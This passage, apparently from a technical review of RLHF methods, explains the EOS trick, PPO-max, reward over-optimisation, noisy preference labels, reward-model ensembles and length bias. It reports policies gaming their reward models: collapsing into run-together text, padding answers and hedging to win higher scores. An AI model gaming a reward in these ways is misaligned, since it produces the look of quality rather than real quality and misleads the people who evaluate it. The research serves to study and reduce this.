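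The reward model outputs a number at every token of a summary, but its training loss uses only the number at the EOS token, so the others aren't trained to be meaningful. For one summary that begins "Been with GF", the smallest reward model output −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token, and only the last of these is a score. If the policy hits the length limit before it writes an EOS token, the summary has no valid score.

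OpenAI's published policy always ended its summaries within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues tried to work out how OpenAI had achieved this and arrived at a procedure they call the **EOS trick**:

1. The policy writes a fixed number of tokens, continuing even after an EOS token. The number is 48 in OpenAI's version and 53 in theirs, because Pythia divides text into tokens differently.
2. The program finds the first EOS token and replaces everything after it with padding.
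3. The reward model scores what remains. If there is no EOS token, the program gives the summary a fixed score of −1.

They found the code for the first two steps in OpenAI's release. They inferred the −1 from the 2019 work, where OpenAI gave that score to a continuation with no full stop in the right place.

The trick gives every summary a valid score by assigning −1 to any that lack an EOS token, which usually penalises those that run on. But in two examples that Huang and colleagues print, their largest reward model gives finished summaries from the smallest SFT model −3.4 and −4.0, so a policy that writes such summaries would score higher by never finishing. The −1 becomes a penalty once the policy's finished summaries usually score above it. The trick also doesn't help a model with the padding mistake. If no summary contains an EOS token, all of them get −1, so PPO can't use the score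 to distinguish between them.

The idea has become standard. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents scoring at the EOS token and penalising overlong answers as the solution to a cap on length. The reward formula in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, also places the whole score at the EOS token. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a different fix, which replaces the last token of a cut-off answer with an EOS token. This lets the reward model score the answer but adds no fixed penalty for exceeding the length cap.

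### Where the other details came from

The table shows how Huang and colleagues arrived at the choices that matter most.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Start the value network from the reward model | OpenAI's 2020 paper |
| Shift scores so that reference summaries average 0 | OpenAI's 2020 paper |
| Read the score at the EOS token | OpenAI's 2020 code |
| Write past the EOS token, then cut | OpenAI's 2020 code |
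| Starting weights of the reward model's final layer | Paper and code, which they thought disagreed |
| Turn off dropout | OpenAI's 2019 settings |
| Score unfinished summaries −1 | Inferred from the 2019 work |
| Reuse the supervised training posts for PPO | Guessed; the 2020 appendix contradicts it |
| Use a separate padding token | Their own recommendation |

**Dropout** switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In PPO this causes trouble because the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.10 when it writes a summary and 0.12 when the probability is recomputed with different parts switched off. The ratio is 1.2, which is already at the clipping limit before the policy has been updated. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang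 and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages.

OpenAI's 2020 work initialised the value network as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned something about what makes a summary good. The copy predicts poorly at first, because the reward model's outputs before the EOS token are mostly meaningless negative numbers. But Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this initialisation improved the first updates and reduced drift from the SFT model. OpenAI's published test compared a separate value network with one that shared the policy's parameters, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the initialisation. CarperAI's tutorial initialised the value network from the SFT model instead.

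The final layer of the reward model starts with random weights. Stiennon and colleagues give their distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). But the second number in this notation is usually the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the formula probably matches the code. Someone working only from the paper could still mistake it for the standard deviation. At OpenAI's smaller model size, where d is 2,048, that would make the weights about 45 times too small.

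Huang and colleagues wrongly assumed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 supervised training posts for PPO, which needs posts but not reference summaries. OpenAI trained on one million summaries written by the policy, which would have meant about 8.6 passes through those posts. The appendix to the 2020 paper describes a larger set of 287,790 posts for this stage, with about 5% held out, which works out at fewer than four passes. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies on a less varied set of posts than OpenAI did, but still got good results with the larger models.

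### The runs that failed

Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. The KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other, compared with 18 and 14 for OpenAI's final policies. GPT-3.5 preferred the two failed policies' summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues found long strings of words with no spaces between them in the output, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

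The training succeeded at optimising the total reward, which ended higher in both runs than in the normal ones, even though the KL penalty, with β at 0.05, was about 2.5 in one run and 4.25 in the other. The reward model must have scored the run-together text highly enough to outweigh the penalty. Someone watching only the reward would have picked these two runs as the best, but checking the KL divergence or glancing at the summaries would have revealed the problem.

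OpenAI had also seen over-optimisation when it deliberately trained policies harder against a reward model. It reported none at its normal settings, but it had kept only the best of several reward models. Huang and colleagues used all four of theirs, so their results may be a better guide to what a newcomer should expect from a single attempt.

A small model doesn't have to fail in this way. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO to train models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They also found that errors in the reward model could make a policy collapse into incoherent text. After they added several safeguards, including one that restores the last good weights when an update produces invalid numbers, all fifteen of their setups trained stably. They concluded that success depended more on a fluent SFT model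 and an informative reward than on size. They made their preference pairs artificially, by cutting, shuffling or mismatching texts, so the experiment is related to the Reddit result but does not retest it.

### Does reward whitening help?

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without the reward whitening used in OpenAI's 2019 code. Whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate. Among summaries of similar relative length, the two kinds of policy did about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come from the shorter summaries.

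Havrilla and colleagues had recommended dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. They wrote that this "significantly improves performance", though in their appendix they call it a small boost. Unlike OpenAI's similar-sounding whitening, division alone doesn't give every token an extra amount, so both findings could be right.

Practice on reward whitening still varies. Haque and colleagues whiten the rewards and then cut off anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, which limits the effect of any single extreme score. The sample settings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) use the same β (0.05) and λ (0.95) as OpenAI and turn on reward whitening. A comment in the code describes this option as normalising the advantages, which is a separate step. Anyone who copies these settings may unintentionally get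 shorter answers.

### GPT-3.5 in place of people

The figure of nearly 80% is higher than the 61% that OpenAI reported for its 1.3-billion-parameter policy, but the two aren't directly comparable. The models differ in size and pretraining. OpenAI's figure also came from labelers it had trained for the task, whereas Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which summary better covered the important points, judging by accuracy, coverage and coherence. They randomised the order of the two summaries because LLM judges can favour a summary for its position.

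Huang and colleagues compared their reward models with GPT-3.5 on pairs that had human labels, but they don't report how often GPT-3.5 agreed with those labels. That figure would have helped readers judge what the win rate implies about human preferences. The agreement rates they do report are puzzling. The smallest reward model agreed with people 62.8% of the time but with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that it had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. The two larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with people, perhaps because a single labeler's choices are noisier than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may also favor longer summaries, since the policies' win rates rose with summary length.

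Some of the reproduction doesn't depend on the judge. The reward models' accuracies were measured against OpenAI's human labels and match the original well. Text without spaces is recognisable as a failure without a judge. Human annotators' judgements in Havrilla and colleagues' experiment also support the claim that RLHF improves on supervised training. OpenAI's best-known comparison, in which a small policy beat a supervised model ten times its size, has no close counterpart in the 2024 work. The largest Pythia model is about seven times the size of the smallest, and half of the smallest model's PPO runs failed.

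### DPO's implicit reward

The team also used its data to test an idea behind DPO. Although DPO has no separate reward model, the trained policy implies one:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the SFT model. With β at 0.05, an answer that has become e² (about 7.4) times as likely has a reward of 0.1. Researchers can therefore test this implicit reward like an ordinary reward model, by measuring how often it is higher for the summary that people preferred.

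Huang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order, with the same learning rate. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on the validation data at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suggested several causes. An ordinary reward model can change its score through one small final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. DPO's loss also covers every token of the answer, and β directly affects that loss.

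This test has a weakness, because settings chosen for a reward model may not suit DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) chose settings for each method separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On data like the training data, they found almost no difference, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. When the prompts or answers came from elsewhere, the ordinary reward model was ahead in more than 90%, and DPO's implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. They saw the same pattern in a model trained on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and tested on news articles. This fits the earlier result, because the Reddit validation data contains many pairings of models that the training data lacks.

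The gap can affect the finished policy. Lin and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that repeatedly generates new answers and ranks them by reward. After two rounds, a policy guided by an ordinary reward model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for one guided by the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They tested the theory that DPO has the harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Their puzzle was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked out correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, although the policy behind it couldn't produce a single correct route.

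They attribute this to the implicit reward depending more on the exact words of an answer. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In their experiments, the implicit reward did worse when they paraphrased or translated the answers. It did as well as the ordinary reward model or better on mathematics and code, subjects further from the training data.

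## Fudan's study of PPO instability and over-optimisation

Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies collapsed into run-together words while their rewards were still rising. A year earlier, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), at Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance, had studied this kind of failure in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They tested the parts of PPO separately on a language model and released the code for PPO-max, their combined version.

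OpenAI described over-optimisation in 2020 and published detailed measurements of it in 2022, before Fudan's study. Those measurements are the baseline for judging what Fudan added.

### What OpenAI had measured

Detecting small changes in quality takes a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

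They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

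PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the strength of over-optimisation. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The paper shows the fitted values of α and β only in charts, so the table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
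| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values the gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Sampling more than that makes the chosen answer worse on average, even though its proxy score is higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that β shrank as the proxy reward model got larger, so larger reward models held up better under optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but over-optimised by about the same amount.

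Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty, the labs' main defence against over-optimisation, is less encouraging. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

Unlike human labelers, who often disagree, the gold model always preferred the answer with the higher gold score. The experiment also can't detect cases where the gold model's scores don't match what people want.

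### How plain PPO collapses

The Fudan team ran most of its tests on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, with a reward model trained on comparisons by professional annotators. With a plain version of PPO, the reward climbed and the training losses settled smoothly. But human and GPT-4 judges did not find that higher rewards meant better answers. The policy had learned fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, a failure Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse.

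The reward curve can't reveal over-optimisation, because the reward comes from the same model that the policy is exploiting. The losses don't help either, because they measure how well the policy and value network meet PPO's objectives. A policy that keeps repeating a high-scoring pattern may be especially easy for the value network to predict.

To find better warning signs, the team compared good and bad runs. Three measurements changed markedly when a policy collapsed:

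- The KL divergence from the SFT model rose.
- Answers became longer.
- Perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token. If it gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and at 0.5 it is 2.

None of the three warning signs depends on the reward model. Low perplexity fits the idea of collapse, since a policy that has settled into a pattern assigns high probability to each next token. Zheng and colleagues could spot serious failures from these signs, but found it hard to tell which of two similar policies was better.

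OpenAI and Anthropic had already plotted reward against KL divergence. Fudan tracked it alongside perplexity and response length, and showed on a model outsiders could use that all three move while the reward and loss curves look healthy.

### What PPO-max contains

The final recipe has eight main parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Part of PPO-max | What it does | What the tests showed |
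|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on each token | Keeps the policy near the SFT model | Long-lasting stability |
| Reward normalisation and clipping | Rescales rewards using past averages, then cuts off extremes | More stable than plain PPO, but signs of collapse still built up |
| Value network pretraining | Trains the value network before the policy starts to change | A steadier start |
| Value network copied from the reward model | Gives it a head start | Starting from the SFT model worked about as well |
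| Small experience buffer | Updates the policy only on recent answers | Old data caused fluctuations late in training |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the size of each update | No clear difference between settings |
| Value loss clipping | Limits changes in the value network's predictions | Conflicted with some changes to the advantages |
| Mixing in pretraining text | Preserves general knowledge | Reduced the drop on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test |

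Zheng and colleagues concluded that limits on how far the policy can move matter most. They called the KL penalty critical and set its coefficient to 0.05, fifty times the value used by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had thought their own penalty might be unnecessary. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, could also stabilise training. But changing one of its thresholds by 10% made a run fail, so the team recommended the KL penalty instead.

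Some tricks from games and robotics did not carry over. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it useful for simulated robots. Changing PPO's clip range also had little effect, which is more consistent with their results on clipping.

The tests have two weaknesses. The team often stopped runs once it had seen enough from the curves, so most of the comparisons are about stability and reveal little about the quality of the finished policy. The parts also interact. Zheng and colleagues tested combinations and name two that converged: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalising and clipping only the rewards and advantages. PPO-max uses a different combination, reward normalisation with value clipping. It still trained stably for 10,000 steps, perhaps because of the KL penalty, but that result is stronger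 evidence for the whole package than for each part.

### How good were the resulting models?

Human annotators compared PPO-max models with the SFT models they started from. In English, the gain was much larger on prompts that invite harmful answers than on ordinary requests for help.

| English prompts | PPO-max preferred | SFT preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
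| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

The team also compared its models with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 as the judge and only the harmlessness prompts. RLHF cut the share of comparisons lost to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% for the English model and from 37% to 29% for the Chinese one. A lower loss rate can come from more ties as well as more wins, and Zheng and colleagues accept that their models "still lag behind" ChatGPT. They go further in their introduction, describing 7- and 13-billion-parameter models with alignment "comparable" to ChatGPT's. They report no separate figures for the 13-billion-parameter model and list the lack of work on model size as a limitation.

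More importantly, these evaluations don't include a policy trained with plain PPO, so they don't show how much of PPO-max's improvement over supervised training came from Fudan's changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had also found that their own versions of RLHF improved on supervised training.

The reward model was another weak point. One English prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The labeler preferred an answer that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that wrongly described kleicha as porridge. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably reveal such problems. After 200 training steps, a reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

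### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A reward model can also learn from bad labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for bad labels in Anthropic's public comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models.

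A clearly positive average means the models score the labeler's preferred answer higher, and an average near zero means they score the two answers about the same. For example, one user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, the other asked what kind of program, and the average difference was 0.0027. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored 9.16 higher on average than an answer that offered one.

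The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs. On those pairs, the models on average scored the answer the labeler had rejected higher than the one the labeler had chosen, even though they had trained on that label.

Wang and colleagues checked the method by having GPT-4 label pairs that the reward models had not trained on.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
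| Lowest average difference | 16.4% |
| Average difference near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest average difference | 95.6% |

The team also split the training data into tenths by average difference and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation labels, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. They therefore treated the lowest 20% of the data as mostly incorrect and the next 20% as ambiguous.

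These are rough estimates of the error rate. All ten models learned from the same labelers, so their vote reflects the majority's taste, and a sincere but unusual preference looks just like a mistake. Anthropic's data also combines two goals that can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both sets largely solved this, but some labels may still look wrong only because the labeler was applying the other standard. GPT-4's judgements are useful as a second opinion, but they don't amount to a check by humans.

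The 25% figure fits well with Anthropic's earlier results. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers each get it wrong 25% of the time, independently. They would agree when both are right or both are wrong, or 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues had reported agreement of about 63%. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would have to be about 37%. Readers could therefore already have inferred from Anthropic's paper that the labels were very noisy. Wang and colleagues added an estimate of which labels were doubtful and published it for the whole dataset.

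This let the team try to repair the data by reversing the labels with negative averages, or by softening them so that the reward model would not become too confident. They then ran PPO with no KL penalty. The KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training with the ordinary reward model, but rose steadily with the repaired labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on 100 ordinary ones.

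Given this result, the KL penalty that seemed indispensable in Part I may have been partly compensating for a faulty reward model. That could also help explain why Anthropic needed such a small penalty, although Anthropic's labels were just as noisy, and its much larger reward models are a likelier reason. KL divergence still rose steadily, leaving the policy free to drift, so a longer run might have failed later.

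Another experiment in Part II shows such a delayed failure. The team updated the reward model between rounds of PPO so that it could still distinguish between the policy's newer answers. On harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the policy to the SFT model in 48% of comparisons after one round and 72% after three. In the fourth round the figure fell to 68%, while the reward kept rising.

### Does over-optimisation need noisy labels?

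Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) examined the role of noise more directly in *AlpacaFarm*, a set of tools for testing RLHF cheaply. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies on three kinds of labels: from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices were reversed 25% of the time.

With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as the reward increased, but with the single GPT-4 prompt they did not fall. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), though it was far more consistent. Its labels differed from the majority of its own repeated answers about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

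Dubois and colleagues concluded that inconsistent labels contribute to over-optimisation by making the reward model worse. But Gao and colleagues' policies over-optimised even though their labels were perfectly consistent. AlpacaFarm's runs with GPT-4 may have ended before performance peaked, and GPT-4 also judged the results in that comparison.

The team also asked crowdworkers to compare finished policies with OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

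| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on single-prompt GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Among the simulated labels, the consistent ones produced a better policy. The human labels were noisier than GPT-4's but did better still, so it also matters whether labels reflect the preferences of the people who judge the result.

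AlpacaFarm provides the most important support for OpenAI's finding, because people supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), another outside study, extends the finding to DPO and related methods. It fits the PPO formula to these methods' GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well and has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall in performance therefore seems more general than the exact equation for it.

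### Can several reward models prevent it?

Wang and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to find bad labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it during optimisation instead. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
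- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8, and all five give another answer 1.3. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4, because one model scores it much higher than the others do. Its worst-case score is only 0.9. Its variance is 0.5, so with λ at 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 1.15. Both cautious methods therefore rank the second answer higher.

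Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

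Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance. The KL penalty was therefore more useful than Gao and colleagues had found, because a light penalty with an ensemble did better than a strong penalty alone.

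Five reward models take more memory and computing time than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less of both, in which one network has three final layers that each produce a score. In the experiment, the gold score again rose and then fell under ordinary PPO. The network with three final layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models.

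An ensemble can help only when its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues' five models shared a pretrained model and every training label, so a bias in either could cause the same error in all five. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion than Coste and colleagues, stating in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

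### How much more data would help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. In September 2026 three researchers at MIT proposed one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

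M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence the policy may use, σ the spread in quality among answers, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so even a perfect reading of the data can't do much better than that.

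The logarithm makes progress slow. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The overall pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

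The formula gives an upper bound on the gain but does not explain why quality falls after the peak. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no PPO training or human labels. If the result holds for RLHF in practice, a developer would need about 2.7 times as many comparisons to move the policy one more unit of KL from its starting point without exceeding what the data can support.

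## Response length as the source of reward gains

The Fudan team treated lengthening answers as a sign that a policy was collapsing. But answers also get longer in RLHF runs that look healthy, and people often prefer longer ones, so some of PPO's apparent gains may come from extra length. OpenAI examined this possibility in 2020. A group of mostly academic researchers studied it again in 2023 and concluded that length mattered much more than people had thought.

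### What OpenAI had reported

OpenAI chose the range of 24 to 48 tokens for its Reddit summaries partly to limit the effect of length on quality. The policies still learned to write longer summaries within that limit, because labelers preferred them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore estimated how the comparisons would have come out at equal lengths. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from the policies that wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. It amounts to

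P(A beats B) = σ( q_A − q_B + c log(len_A / len_B) )

where q_A and q_B stand for the quality of the two policies, len is the length of a summary, and c reflects how strongly labelers favour longer summaries. At equal lengths the last term is zero, and the rest gives the length-controlled preference.

Suppose c is 1 and a policy whose summaries are 25% longer wins 70% of comparisons. A 70% win rate corresponds to a value of 0.85 inside the brackets, and length contributes log 1.25, or 0.22, of that. Subtracting length's contribution leaves about 0.62, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%. In the actual results, controlling for length similarly lowered the policies' win rates over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained only about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model.

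Correcting for length can have a much larger effect. On news articles, labelers gave the first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written highlights 5.54, but the first three sentences were about 50% longer. A similar regression estimated that they would score 5.68 at equal length, which removes about four-fifths of their lead.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. They had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other labelers and the reward model to choose between each original and its edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, the labelers and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both chose the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, labelers chose the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model chose it only 63% of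 the time according to the paper's main text, or 66% in the appendix.

OpenAI's researchers gave length less attention in their next papers. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and they reported win rates without adjusting them for length. Their labelers spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could rate the answers separately for unsupported claims, irrelevant material and coherence, but the reward model learned only from the final judgment of better, worse or equal. That judgment doesn't show whether a longer answer won because of its content or because it looked thorough.

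Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model responded that nobody could accurately predict it, then listed the factors involved before offering some outcomes. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may therefore have rewarded hedging, which the reward model then learned to reward too. This is a plausible way for longer answers to earn more reward, but the paper does not adjust its main win rates for length.

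### Three datasets and a small training budget

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Xu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, Princeton and Salesforce, focuses on response length. They wrote that earlier studies had noticed responses growing longer but had largely dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. That is unfair to the 2020 paper, which measured the effect of length. But nobody had checked how far the pattern extended beyond short summaries until the team tested it on three public datasets.

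| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Comparisons | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions | OpenAI's labelers | 19,600 | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 100,000 | 236 tokens |
| RLCD | Conversation | Generated by a language model | 40,000 | 45 tokens |

The RLCD pairs start from prompts in Anthropic's public data. A language model wrote both answers, and for the one to be rejected it received an extra instruction, such as to be unhelpful. WebGPT is therefore the only one of the three datasets in which people directly compared two answers.

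The policies and reward models were based on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. To save memory, the team used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, their version trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each PPO run lasted 150 to 200 steps of 64 answers, or roughly 10,000 to 13,000 answers, compared with a million in OpenAI's summarisation work. A run took about 32 GPU-hours, while OpenAI had needed about 320 GPU-days for its larger policy.

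Singhal and colleagues judged the results on 500 test prompts per dataset using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, here 12 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models. They warned that these annotators might themselves favour long answers, and relied more on the reward model's scores.

PPO appeared to work on all three datasets. The reward rose, and the judges preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% of the time on RLCD. The answers also became longer on every dataset.

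### The non-length reward gain

A reward can rise because the policy writes better-scoring answers of the same length or because it writes longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. They compared the average rewards within each bucket and then averaged the differences:

NRG = Σ_b w_b ( R_PPO,b − R_SFT,b )

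NRG is the non-length reward gain. R_PPO,b and R_SFT,b are the two models' average rewards in bucket b, and w_b is that bucket's share of all answers from both models.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each model and only two buckets.

| | 81–100 tokens | 181–200 tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80 answers, average 0.0 | 20 answers, average 1.0 | 0.20 |
| PPO policy | 20 answers, average 0.1 | 80 answers, average 1.1 | 0.90 |
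| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so the non-length reward gain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, or one-seventh of the total gain of 0.70. The rest comes from the policy writing many more answers in the length range where scores are a full point higher.

The actual results differed widely between datasets.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, SFT model | 100 | 59 | 203 |
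| Average length, PPO policy | 230 | 94 | 257 |
| Growth in length | 130% | 59% | 27% |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 27% | 53% |

The share of the reward gain not due to length is highest where answers grew least. The SFT answers on Stack were already close to the 256-token limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. After PPO the average length was at the limit, so nearly every answer was cut off. A fixed penalty for unfinished answers, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 code, would discourage this.

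The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks. The measure can compare rewards only in length buckets that contain answers from both the policy and the SFT model, and there were few of these because the policy's answers were so much longer. The team therefore also trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.12, three times the usual value. With this setting, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens, and 15% of the reward gain was not due to length, compared with 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The 15% figure is better supported than the 2% figure, though it describes a policy with a much smaller total gain (0.20).

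Singhal and colleagues state in their introduction that PPO's improvements disappear on two of the datasets when they compare answers of similar length. The claim is nearly true for WebGPT but overstates the result for RLCD.

The measure also attributes to length any gain from qualities that change along with length. If an answer earns more reward because it explains two causes when the SFT model's answer explained one, it will probably fall in a longer bucket, and the whole gain counts as a length gain. A low share means that the policy found few better-scoring answers of the same length, but the extra words may still have been useful.

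### Rewarding length alone

The team then removed the reward model and trained policies with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

R*(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer matches the target length L, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. With L at 156, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, one of 156 earns 1, and one of 234 earns 0.5 again. They kept the usual KL penalty but also tried the reward without it. As a simpler baseline, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

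The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with its average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
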